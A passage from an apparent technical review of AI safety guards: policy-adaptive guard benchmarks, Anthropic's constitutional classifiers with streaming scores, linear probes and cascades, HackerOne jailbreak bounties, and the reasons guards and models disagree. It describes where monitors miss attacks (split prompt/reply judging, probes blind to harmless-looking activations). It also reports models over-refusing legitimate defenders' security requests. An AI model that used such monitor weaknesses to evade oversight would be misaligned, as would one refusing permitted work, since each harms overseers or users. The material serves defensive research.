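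A threshold then sets the estimated share of raters who must object before a text is flagged. A score of 0.5 for the painkiller question would be an estimate that half of such raters would object, even if the guard could predict the split very well. Flagging everything above 0.3 would let a sizable minority of raters decide what is flagged. Wróbel and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the people who deploy the guard, but in their own tests they counted a text as harmful when at least 60% of raters agreed that it was.

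Annotators influence most guards because they label the examples. Bielik Guard shows their disagreement as percentages, where a majority vote would hide it. Its developers recruited them through webinars, social media and the community around Polish language models, so the percentages describe the people who volunteered and not necessarily the Polish public.

### Do guards follow a policy that has changed?

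Policies written at run time are useful only if the guard applies the new text. Meta's 2023 experiment with OpenAI's taxonomy couldn't show whether a guard does this, because the two policies agreed on most of the test prompts. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that developers have usually trained and tested their guards, including Llama Guard, under a single policy.

Hoover and colleagues built the DynaBench dataset to test guard models on unfamiliar rules. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined those into 40,000 policies with simulated conversations. The separate test set has 543 examples, and none of its rules appear in the training data. Some of its policies are stricter than ordinary safety rules, while others allow content that a guard might usually flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting.

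The table gives F1 scores in percent. WildGuard is another open safety guard, and GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B are general-purpose models.

| Model | Average on six safety benchmarks | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 72.1 | 13.1 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.1 | 73.1 |

The older guards did well on familiar harms and badly on new rules, but Llama Guard 3's score is not quite a fair measure of its flexibility. Hoover and colleagues put each policy into one custom category called "Policy Violations", which could include rules that have little to do with safety, such as a limit of three sentences per response. The test also has long policies and multi-turn conversations.

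Some of the failure may come from the format. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases presented in several formats, including longer conversations and records of agents' actions. Its F1 on DynaBench rose by 18 points, even though the training was designed to vary the cases' format rather than the policy.

Training on varied rules helped much more. Hoover and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B, which scored 26.7% on DynaBench. Training it on conventional safety data raised that to 33.3%, while training it on DynaBench's own data raised it to 75.4%. On WildGuard's safety test, the model trained on safety data did better, scoring 79.6% against 68.0% for the one trained on DynaBench. A model trained on a mix of the two datasets scored above 70% on both tests, but on each test it scored lower than the better of the two models trained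 on a single dataset.

OpenAI used a stricter test, which gave a model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected label for every policy. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got 46.3% of the inputs completely right and the 20b version got 43.6%, against about 32% for the general models they came from. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner got 52.2%. Requiring every label to match makes these scores lower than the accuracy on a single policy. For example, a guard that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score about 47% if its errors were independent. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

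The test shows that training a model to read policies helps. But OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so written policies haven't made labeled data obsolete.

Suleymanov and colleagues tested a bigger change of subject by replacing CourtGuard's safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism and giving it 100 edits, half of them vandalism. CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b both classified 90% correctly. The underlying general model got 86%, only four fewer edits, so it evidently had most of the ability already.

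CourtGuard was also given passages from European privacy and copyright law. A legal expert agreed with it on 31 of 33 cases (93.9%), but the expert was reviewing CourtGuard's reasoning and verdicts, which makes agreement more likely than if the expert had judged the cases independently. Both experiments moved to a new subject, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a new policy permits something the guard has learned to flag.

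Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested that directly in *LPG*. As Meta had done in training Llama Guard, they deleted only the rule that a piece of content violated, so the correct verdict changed from "unsafe" to "safe". In a separate test, they changed only the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdict.

| Model | F1 with the full policy | Correct change to "safe" after deletion | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order |
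|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | 64% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 55.1% | 82% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6% | 36% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

DynaGuard, which its developers trained specifically to follow new policies, did worst on the deletion test. In most cases it still flagged the conversation after the rule was deleted, which suggests that it doesn't follow its policy closely. A good DynaBench score isn't enough to show that a guard does, because a guard can score well partly by recognizing conversations that look like violations.

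Plain Qwen3-4B caught so few violations with the full policy that its 64% may partly reflect a tendency to answer "safe". The version with reasoning is a better comparison because its F1 was close to DynaGuard's. As with Meta's relabeled examples, a remaining rule may cover the same content, but that problem affects all three models and probably doesn't explain the 46-point gap.

When Li and colleagues removed every rule, all three models labeled almost everything safe, so DynaGuard wasn't simply applying a memorized policy either. It seems to need some policy before it flags content, but not necessarily the relevant rule. Li and colleagues conclude that DynaGuard's training eroded its ability to reason about policies. Their comparison doesn't establish this, since DynaGuard-8B came from a larger Qwen model than the one they compared it with. They were also introducing a competing guard.

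Several developers now train guards to adapt when the policy changes. *SingGuard* (2026) warns that putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the guard will follow it. Its developers relabel the same content under different policies, as Meta did, and also add rules from outside the original taxonomy. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, do something similar for AI agents, where one business may allow an action that another forbids. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) scores image guards on whether they change their verdict when the policy changes but the image doesn't.

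A guard can reach the correct verdict and still give a misleading confidence score. Pham and colleagues measured the gap between guards' confidence and their accuracy. Every public guard they tested had an average gap of more than 30 percentage points on at least one unfamiliar kind of input. These inputs included new policies and records of agents' actions. A business that rewrites its policy therefore can't assume its old score threshold still works, and should recheck it on examples labeled under the new policy.

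## How do constitutional classifiers judge a reply while it is being written?

As a model writes its reply, a constitutional classifier keeps estimating whether the finished reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the reply off. Anthropic's first version, published in January 2025, judged the prompt and the reply separately. Its second, published in January 2026, judges them together and relies mostly on a tiny classifier that reads the generating model's internal activations. The second version uses much less compute but is less separate from the model it monitors.

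### A new score after every token

Sharma and colleagues used an input classifier and an output classifier alongside the generating model. The input classifier classified the prompt once. The output classifier took only the reply as input and produced a new score after every token.

That score is the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, although most of the reply may not be written yet. Suppose the score is 0.02 after the first sentence, 0.10 after the second and 0.64 partway through the third. With a threshold of 0.5, the system stops the reply there, and the user sees only the part already written.

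The Qwen team needed a label for every token to train its streaming guard. Anthropic's method needs only one label per reply, y, which is 1 if the reply as a whole is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The classifier tries to predict that label after every token, and training adjusts it to make this loss as small as possible:

L = λ · L_NTP + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here pₜ is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the reply is harmful. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty of −ln(pₜ) if the reply is harmful and −ln(1 − pₜ) if it is harmless, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. L_NTP is the usual loss for predicting the next token. Adding it, with weight λ, helps keep the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely.

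The system can't take back a stop, so in practice the outcome depends on the highest score so far. Training directly on that maximum can be unstable, because the classifier then learns from only one token in each reply. Sharma and colleagues therefore started by training on the score at each token and shifted gradually to the maximum over the first three quarters of training.

The output classifier can stop a reply after the user has already seen harmful text. In a test on 10,000 replies to attacks, the system blocked 9,670. Sharma and colleagues took the replies that the output classifier had blocked, cut each one off where the classifier would have stopped it, and had a language model judge the part the user would already have seen. That part was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. A test that scores only complete replies would count all 117 as successful blocks.

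### The 2025 tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programs paying outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 actively took part, trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain. Anthropic worries more about these than about single leaked answers because someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions in a row to make a weapon.

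The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. When Anthropic required detail similar to that model's, the best tester answered six questions across all their reports. One report appeared to succeed, but the classifier had flagged the reply, and a bug in the surrounding software then let up to 128 more tokens through.

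The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict to sell. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted content, recalibrated the thresholds and switched to a smaller model for the classifiers.

| Version | What the constitution covers | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype attacked by the testers | Four kinds of weapons | About 44% |
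| Improved version | The same | About 1.74% |
| Improved version | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

The paper's best-known figures, thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak and a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals, therefore come from different systems. This increase was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

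The main test of the improved chemical-weapons version used automated attacks, including kinds missing from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of them on its own and over 95% with the classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also reports that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak, but it does not specify which version of the system the jailbreak defeated.

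Most of the protection seems to have come from the input classifier. On a sample of the human testers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the generating model alone, 2% with an input classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 14% rate is low partly because many testers had softened their questions until the answers were no longer very harmful.

The improved classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In the traffic Anthropic used for this estimate, the average prompt was about 19,300 tokens and the average reply about 600, so about 97% of the text the two classifiers read was prompt.

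Sharma and colleagues also use a simple model, meant only as an illustration, to argue that an imperfect guard could still prevent a lot of harm. They assume that making a weapon takes 50 steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Without a guard, the chance of completing all 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Based on their best tester, they assume that with the guard 60% of answers are fully detailed and 40% are half-detailed. The chance of success per step falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of completing all 50 falls to 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million. This result holds only if a failed step ends the attempt, but real attackers could try again.

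### Judging the exchange

Further testing at Anthropic showed that judging the prompt and the reply separately missed some attacks, because some exchanges look harmless until a classifier reads both parts together. The attacks that exploited this also made the generating model less capable. Its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% in one example and to 32.3% in another. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) do not find this very reassuring, because the damage varied so much that attackers could probably find methods that weaken the model less.

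Cunningham and colleagues use an exchange classifier, which first judges the prompt alone, then judges the prompt and reply together after each batch of tokens the generating model writes. This needed no new kind of training, because they took their existing input classifier and kept running it as the reply was written.

To compare the exchange classifier with the older system, researchers rebuilt the older one with current data and set both to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Testers tried to get answers to eight weapons questions. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such failures of the older system in 695,000 attempts and two of the exchange classifier in 226,000. Four of the older system's failures and one of the exchange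 classifier's covered all eight questions. Those four took an average of 27 hours each to find, while the one against the exchange classifier took about 100.

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the older system because a larger model, rather than a small one, now had to read the replies.

### Checking cheaply first

A cascade cuts this cost. If the cheap first-stage classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share f of exchanges goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

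c₁ + f · c₂

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first classifier was a language model about a third the size of the second, and it sent about 10% of exchanges on to the second. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first classifier accounts for about 77% of that because it reads every exchange.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. But the second-stage classifier by itself already used three times less, because Cunningham and colleagues had also moved to newer models and more efficient software. The cascade therefore accounts for only the remaining factor of about 1.8. To save much more, they needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

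### The linear probe

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each with its own activations, which it computes anyway in order to write its reply. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight learned in training and adds up the results:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, W holds the weights and b is a constant. The second formula turns the score zₜ into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 to 0.88 and a score of −2 to 0.12.

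Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much computation a probe saves, using Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. A probe on all the layers of the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

A probe this simple is prone to spikes, where one odd token gets a very high score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the score over the last M tokens:

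z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

The average covers M = 16 tokens. Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2. On its own, the last token would have a probability of 0.9997, which would exceed almost any threshold. The average score is (8 − 30) / 16 ≈ −1.4, a probability of about 0.2, so the reply continues. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. The deployed system uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

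### Why a harmless opening shouldn't count against the probe

The labels create a harder problem because each one applies to a whole exchange. Two replies might open with the same paragraph about how factories store chemicals, then continue with safety rules in one and instructions for a weapon in the other. The first is labeled 0 and the second 1, so the shared paragraph appears in training once as harmless and once as harmful. An ordinary loss would train the probe to score that paragraph 0.5, even though it is harmless in both replies. The probe would then score every question about factory storage as suspicious.

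Cunningham and colleagues fix this by giving some positions in the exchange more weight than others:

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, p̄ₜ), where wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

p̄ₜ is the probability corresponding to the averaged score z̄ₜ. The weights add up to 1, and positions with high scores get most of the weight. τ controls how strongly the weights favor high-scoring positions, and Anthropic used τ = 1.

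For example, if a reply had only two positions, an opening with a score of −4 and a later passage with a score of 3, the opening would get a weight of about 0.001 and the later passage about 0.999.

| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: the probe was right to wait | 2.03 | 0.05 |
| Harmless: the probe raised a false alarm | 1.53 | 3.05 |

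Equal weights give the probe a large loss for scoring the opening as harmless, even though it caught the harmful passage, while Anthropic's weights reduce that loss to almost nothing. Anthropic's weights also roughly double the penalty for a false alarm, which suits a system where one high score is enough to end a reply. A harmful exchange with low scores throughout still produces a large loss, because the weights always add up to 1.

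Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, with every classifier set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The probe did better than the small language model from the first cascade and nearly as well as the larger one. About 1.4% of the attacks got past it. Using fewer layers made it worse, as did removing either the averaging or the weights. It also beat probes trained on the highest score so far, the approach from 2025. Its main weakness was flagging harmless scientific requests more often.

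### Combining the two scores

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange too. The system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The two cases below and the thresholds are invented. Suppose the system sends an exchange to the second stage when the probe's score is above 1 and blocks it when the final score is above 1.

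| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks how inspectors detect banned chemicals | 2.0 | −3.0 | 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25 | The reply continues |
| A user disguises a request for help making one | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.65 + 0.18 = 1.83 | The system blocks the reply |

In the student's case, the probe flags the exchange, but the classifier clears it. In the second case, the classifier's score is below 1, and the probe's score determines the outcome. The probe therefore affects the final decision as well as selecting which exchanges go to the classifier. An exchange that stays below the first threshold is let through on the probe's score alone, because it never reaches the classifier.

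From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, a trial that records a system's verdicts without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have blocked 0.05% of all traffic. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of the exchanges it received.

It isn't clear how many of the 500 would be mistakes. In its summary, Anthropic calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as a share of all queries, which would include any real attacks.

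### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues report these results for the four designs:

| System | Cost, with the older system at 100 | Serious failures per thousand attempts | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, prompt and reply judged separately | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
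| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final system uses the least compute, roughly 1% of what the generating model uses, according to Anthropic. Most of the saving over the first cascade follows from the formula for average compute. When the first stage uses almost no compute and passes 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, the average falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, roughly a factor of eight.

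However, the final system refuses more traffic than the two designs before it. In its summary, Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, which comes from comparing 0.05% with the 0.38 points from 2025. The drop is about a third when compared with the older system as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it.

It also has the lowest rate of serious failures, but that rate is based on a single failure in about 198,000 attempts, which took testers an estimated 1,736 hours. At the first cascade's failure rate, the same number of attempts would produce 1.7 failures on average, and chance alone would give one or none about half the time. There is better evidence that exchange classifiers improve on the older design, since the three systems that use them together had eight failures in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older system's rate.

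The tests also changed between systems. The systems protected different Claude models, and for the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers more guidance. No tester in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for the final system, or one for the first cascade that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

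The developer ran all of these tests itself, on a handful of questions about weapons. They don't show how well the same design would detect fraud or encouragement of self-harm, where harmful replies are harder to distinguish from acceptable ones and an attacker may need only one answer.

### How separate is this judge?

Llama Guard is a separate program that can check any chatbot's text, but the probe is much more closely tied to the model writing the reply. Its only input is that model's activations, and a probe trained on one model won't work on another. Anthropic's summary compares these activations to Claude's "gut intuitions". The probe computes only a weighted sum of them, so it will miss a dangerous request that produces activations much like those of a harmless one.

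The second stage is a separate model from the one it monitors, but the two (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) come from the same family and probably share much of their training. The probe isn't independent of the other classifiers either. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on the same exchanges, using labels from another classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, but they note that labels taken directly from the constitution's data gave similar results.

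Even so, the probe and the external classifier seem to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the testers' attacks by each classifier's score and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was lower between the probe and the larger external classifier than between the two external classifiers.

A lower correlation between rankings doesn't by itself prove that the errors are more independent, because the rankings include attacks that both classifiers caught as well as those they missed. Combining classifiers gives more direct evidence. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger external classifier let through far fewer attacks than using either alone, while averaging the scores of the two external classifiers helped only a little. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair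 on the same attacks they measured success on, which somewhat inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well for the pair with the probe.

A judge's independence depends on what it reads as well as on who built it. Two language models that read the same text and have similar training may add little to each other, while a simple probe inside the watched model can catch things that both miss. But Cunningham and colleagues compared only Anthropic's own classifiers. They didn't test an external guard from another company, which might be more independent still because it would have different training data and a different policy.

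### OpenAI's two tiers

The cascade described in OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra first checks for risky topics such as biology, whereas Anthropic's probe is designed to detect harmful exchanges from the start. Cunningham and colleagues draw the same contrast with OpenAI's earlier systems.

OpenAI's first tier would send nearly all of a virologist's routine questions to the second tier because of their subject, while Anthropic's probe could clear many of them. But recognizing a topic is easier than recognizing harm, so OpenAI's first tier is less likely to let a dangerous request through by misjudging the user's purpose.

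OpenAI uses several topic classifiers in the first tier, some of which read activations, and passes a message to the second tier if any of them flags it. This catches more than a single classifier would, but the classifiers' false alarms also add up. The second tier is a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. Its verdict comes with a threat category that a reviewer can check against the policy, whereas Anthropic's weighted sum produces only a number.

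The two companies also differ in how much they let activations influence the decision. OpenAI adds activation classifiers for higher-risk uses and trains them separately for each generating model. These classifiers can pause a reply but can't block it. In Anthropic's system, the probe has 55% of the weight in the final decision, so a high enough probe score can block a reply that the external classifier classifies as harmless.

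## When do the guard and the generating model disagree, and why?

The guard and the generating model disagree when the model answers a request that the guard flags, or refuses one that the guard would pass. Sometimes one of them is wrong. But they may also apply different policies or risk tolerances, in which case each can be right by its own standard.

### Four combinations

| | The guard passes | The guard flags |
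|---|---|---|
| **The model answers** | A user asks how long to boil an egg, and the model explains | A user mentions suicidal thoughts, and the model replies kindly but gives no link to a helpline |
| **The model refuses** | A student defending a computer network asks for help analyzing malware, and the model declines | A user asks for an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords, and the model declines |

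The two systems agree about the egg and the password email, and disagree about the malware and the suicidal user.

The table leaves out what the guard was judging, which can change the count of disagreements. A guard that reads only the reply to the password request will pass it, because a refusal contains nothing harmful. This looks like a disagreement because the model refused and the guard passed, but the model was judging the request and the guard was judging the reply.

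WildGuard, released in 2024, avoids this confusion by giving each exchange three separate labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. A developer can then check whether a refused prompt was harmful, and whether an answer to a harmful prompt was itself harmful. The labels are still predictions. If WildGuard wrongly labels the student's malware question harmful, the model's unnecessary refusal will look correct.

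Raw agreement is also a poor measure, because most requests are harmless. Suppose the model refuses 50 of 10,000 requests and the guard flags 50 different ones. They agree on 99% of the requests, but no request is both refused and flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. In this case it is about −0.005.

### Why many disagreements stay hidden

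When a reply is blocked, the user usually can't see what the model would have written. If the guard stopped the prompt before the model finished replying, even the developer's records may not contain a complete reply to compare with the guard's verdict.

Unnecessary refusals are harder to find because the guard passes them and the user sees an ordinary refusal. A developer who reviews only the guard's flags will miss them. The developer needs a shadow deployment, in which the model finishes every reply, to count all four combinations of the model answering or refusing and the guard passing or flagging.

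Companies also choose which interventions to disclose. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5 when a classifier has sent their request to a less capable model, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the launch post omitted other safeguards, described in the system card, on requests about developing advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that these safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. In June, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he believed they were the first silent interventions the company had announced, and he later added that it had backed away from the policy after researchers protested (Willison, 2026).

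### A kind reply that breaks the policy

Suppose a user writes that they no longer want to live. The chatbot responds warmly, asks what has happened and urges the user to call a friend. The reply has no link to health resources, so it breaks Llama Guard's 2023 self-harm rule, even though the chatbot could be responding as its developer trained it to.

A refusal without a link breaks the same rule, so the guard can flag a reply even when the model declined out of caution. A refusal and a flag therefore don't always mean that the model and the guard agree. A guard like GLiGuard, which automatically marks refusals as safe, would pass that reply.

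A reviewer can check Meta's rule quickly, and a link is easy to add. But the rule doesn't cover the quality of the rest of the reply, so a thoughtful message fails if it has no link, even though a curt message with one could pass.

Anthropic instead trains Claude to discuss sensitive topics with care and to distinguish them from attempts to cause harm, according to *Building safeguards for Claude*, and it took advice on self-harm from a crisis-support group. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that in November 2026 the company argued that simply declining to engage with a user in crisis is itself a failure. A bare refusal is therefore a bad reply under both Meta's rule and Anthropic's position, but the two could differ on a supportive reply without a link.

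The link to support can also come from outside the model. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a separate classifier on Claude.ai that detects when someone may need professional support and directs them to it. A guard that reads only the text of the conversation would flag the model's reply for lacking a link even if the user had one on the screen.

The trained guard may not follow the written policy. Meta's labelers put only 96 replies in the self-harm category, of which about 72 would have gone into training. Some of those probably broke the part of the rule that forbids encouraging or enabling self-harm, so Llama Guard's training data may have included very few supportive replies that were unacceptable only because they lacked a link.

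The guard and the model could still disagree in this way if they used the same list of categories. Inan and colleagues note that two policies can have different thresholds for what is allowed even when their taxonomies match exactly.

### Missing context

A guard often has less information than the model. It may receive only the latest exchange, or may not receive the developer's instructions, which could say that the chatbot serves a hospital. In other cases the guard uses information the model lacks. Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* says the company may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for people who repeatedly break its rules. The model could then write the same reply to the same message from two users, and the filters could block one reply but not the other.

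The malware example in the table comes from a study of what happens when the model itself can't verify the context. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) analyzed 2,390 real interactions from a US college competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but 12.2% were refused outright. The refusal rate was 34.3% for malware analysis, 43.8% for system hardening (making a system harder to attack), and zero for log analysis.

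Wording seems to explain much of the difference. Requests containing terms associated with attacks, such as "payload" or "exploit", were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. This held even when students said they were defenders, a claim the model couldn't verify and a real attacker could also make.

Campbell's data cover models' refusals but include no guard verdicts, so they only suggest how the two might disagree. A guard told that the traffic came from an authorized competition could pass all 2,390 requests, including the roughly 290 that the model refused. A guard that reacted to the same words as the model would mostly repeat its mistakes, and the developer would see agreement.

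### A small guard over a large model

A guard may be much smaller than the model it checks and have less specialized knowledge. *ExpGuard* gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, and hiding one could mislead investors. A guard that fails to recognize the term could easily pass the request.

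ExpGuard is a guard trained on material built around 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law. On a test labeled by experts in those fields, it beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on replies. This is decent evidence that specialized knowledge matters, though ExpGuard had the advantage of training on data made in much the same way as the test.

Some of the examples seem to reflect differences over policy more than gaps in knowledge. The training data include a question, labeled harmful, about arbitrage betting, or placing bets with several bookmakers so that their different odds guarantee a profit. According to the explanation for the label, this isn't always illegal, but many platforms forbid it. A guard with accurate knowledge of arbitrage betting could still pass the question.

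*BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of systems that supervise language models, found that newer or larger models within a family improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms, and caught little more harmful content. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had roughly half the false positive rate of Sonnet 4.5. If this holds for guards in general, a false alarm is a likely explanation when a small guard flags something that a larger model from the same family would pass.

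### Learned patterns

The guard and the model can disagree because of their training data, even when they follow the same policy and have the same information. A guard trained on known attacks may learn what those attacks look like without learning what makes a request harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that specialized guards flagged content that resembled known attacks and missed harmful content in unfamiliar formats.

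The same study tested general-purpose models by simply asking them whether a prompt was harmful. On the study's combined score, these models outperformed every specialized system tested, and GPT-4 came first with 0.926. The "bitter lesson" was that general ability mattered more than handcrafted rules or special training.

A year later, *BELLS-O* only partly supported that conclusion. General models were still best at detecting jailbreaks, but specialized classifiers matched the best general models on ordinary content moderation and responded faster. Two dedicated detectors did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Which judge is more likely to be right therefore depends on the type of request.

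### The same estimate but a different decision

The guard and the model can even agree on how likely a request is to be harmful and still act differently. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, C_FN the cost of letting a harmful one through and C_FP the cost of stopping a harmless one. Letting the exchange through has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Stopping it is cheaper when

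p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a developer trains a model to treat a missed harm as four times as bad as a false alarm. The model should then refuse when the probability of harm is above 20%. If the guard covers biological weapons and its developer sets that ratio at 99 to 1, the guard should flag anything above 1%. If both estimate a 10% chance of harm, the model will answer and the guard will flag the reply.

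Generating models don't calculate this tradeoff explicitly, but they differ widely in how they balance harmful replies against unnecessary refusals. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues) tested models with 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime. The experts also wrote yes-or-no questions for grading the replies to each prompt. Every prompt had a harmless counterpart to test for unnecessary refusals. Both scores below are out of 100, and lower is better.

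| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

These models are now old, but the spread shows why a disagreement rate depends on the generating model as well as the guard. If an accurate guard checked DeepSeek-R1, most disagreements would come from the guard flagging the model's answers to the adversarial prompts. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, many more would come from the model refusing harmless requests that the guard would have passed.

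### Claude as its own judge

A developer can also remove the separate guard and ask the generating model for a verdict. In October 2026, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, described how Anthropic does this. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude's assessment covers:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, and what kind of harm
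- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- what led to the assessment, in one sentence.

Users don't see the assessment. Business Today reports that it runs on a large part of Claude's traffic and flags conversations for further investigation, while other safeguards do the blocking.

Having a second model of the same size read every conversation would roughly double the computation. Self-assessment avoids most of this because the system keeps the intermediate results from when Claude processed the conversation, so Claude only has to read the instruction and write the verdict. This adds about ten tokens and less than 2% more computation, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*. The probe-based constitutional classifiers add computation in the same range.

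On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier was a prompted language model, so the 78% measures agreement between two AI judges, not accuracy.

If the stronger classifier flags 1,000 conversations in a million and self-assessment flags 780 of those, the result is 78%. It is 78% whether the other 220 were harmful conversations that self-assessment missed or harmless ones that the stronger classifier flagged by mistake. Harmful conversations that both judges passed don't affect the figure either.

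The false positive rate may have a similar problem. If the stronger classifier's labels were also treated as correct when measuring that rate, any conversation that only self-assessment flagged was counted as a false positive. At a rate of 1%, the same million conversations would include about 9,990 of these, or roughly 13 of every 14 flags. Most would probably be harmless. But Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and such discoveries would be counted as errors under this method.

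According to Prothom Alo, self-assessment flagged more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse in August 2026, all linked to a single customer, and Anthropic reported them to the authorities. The newspaper also describes a test in which researchers left some kinds of fraud and cyberattack out of the training data. Claude still detected 90% of them, so it wasn't just recognizing the kinds of harm it had seen in training.

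### Should the judge come from the same family?

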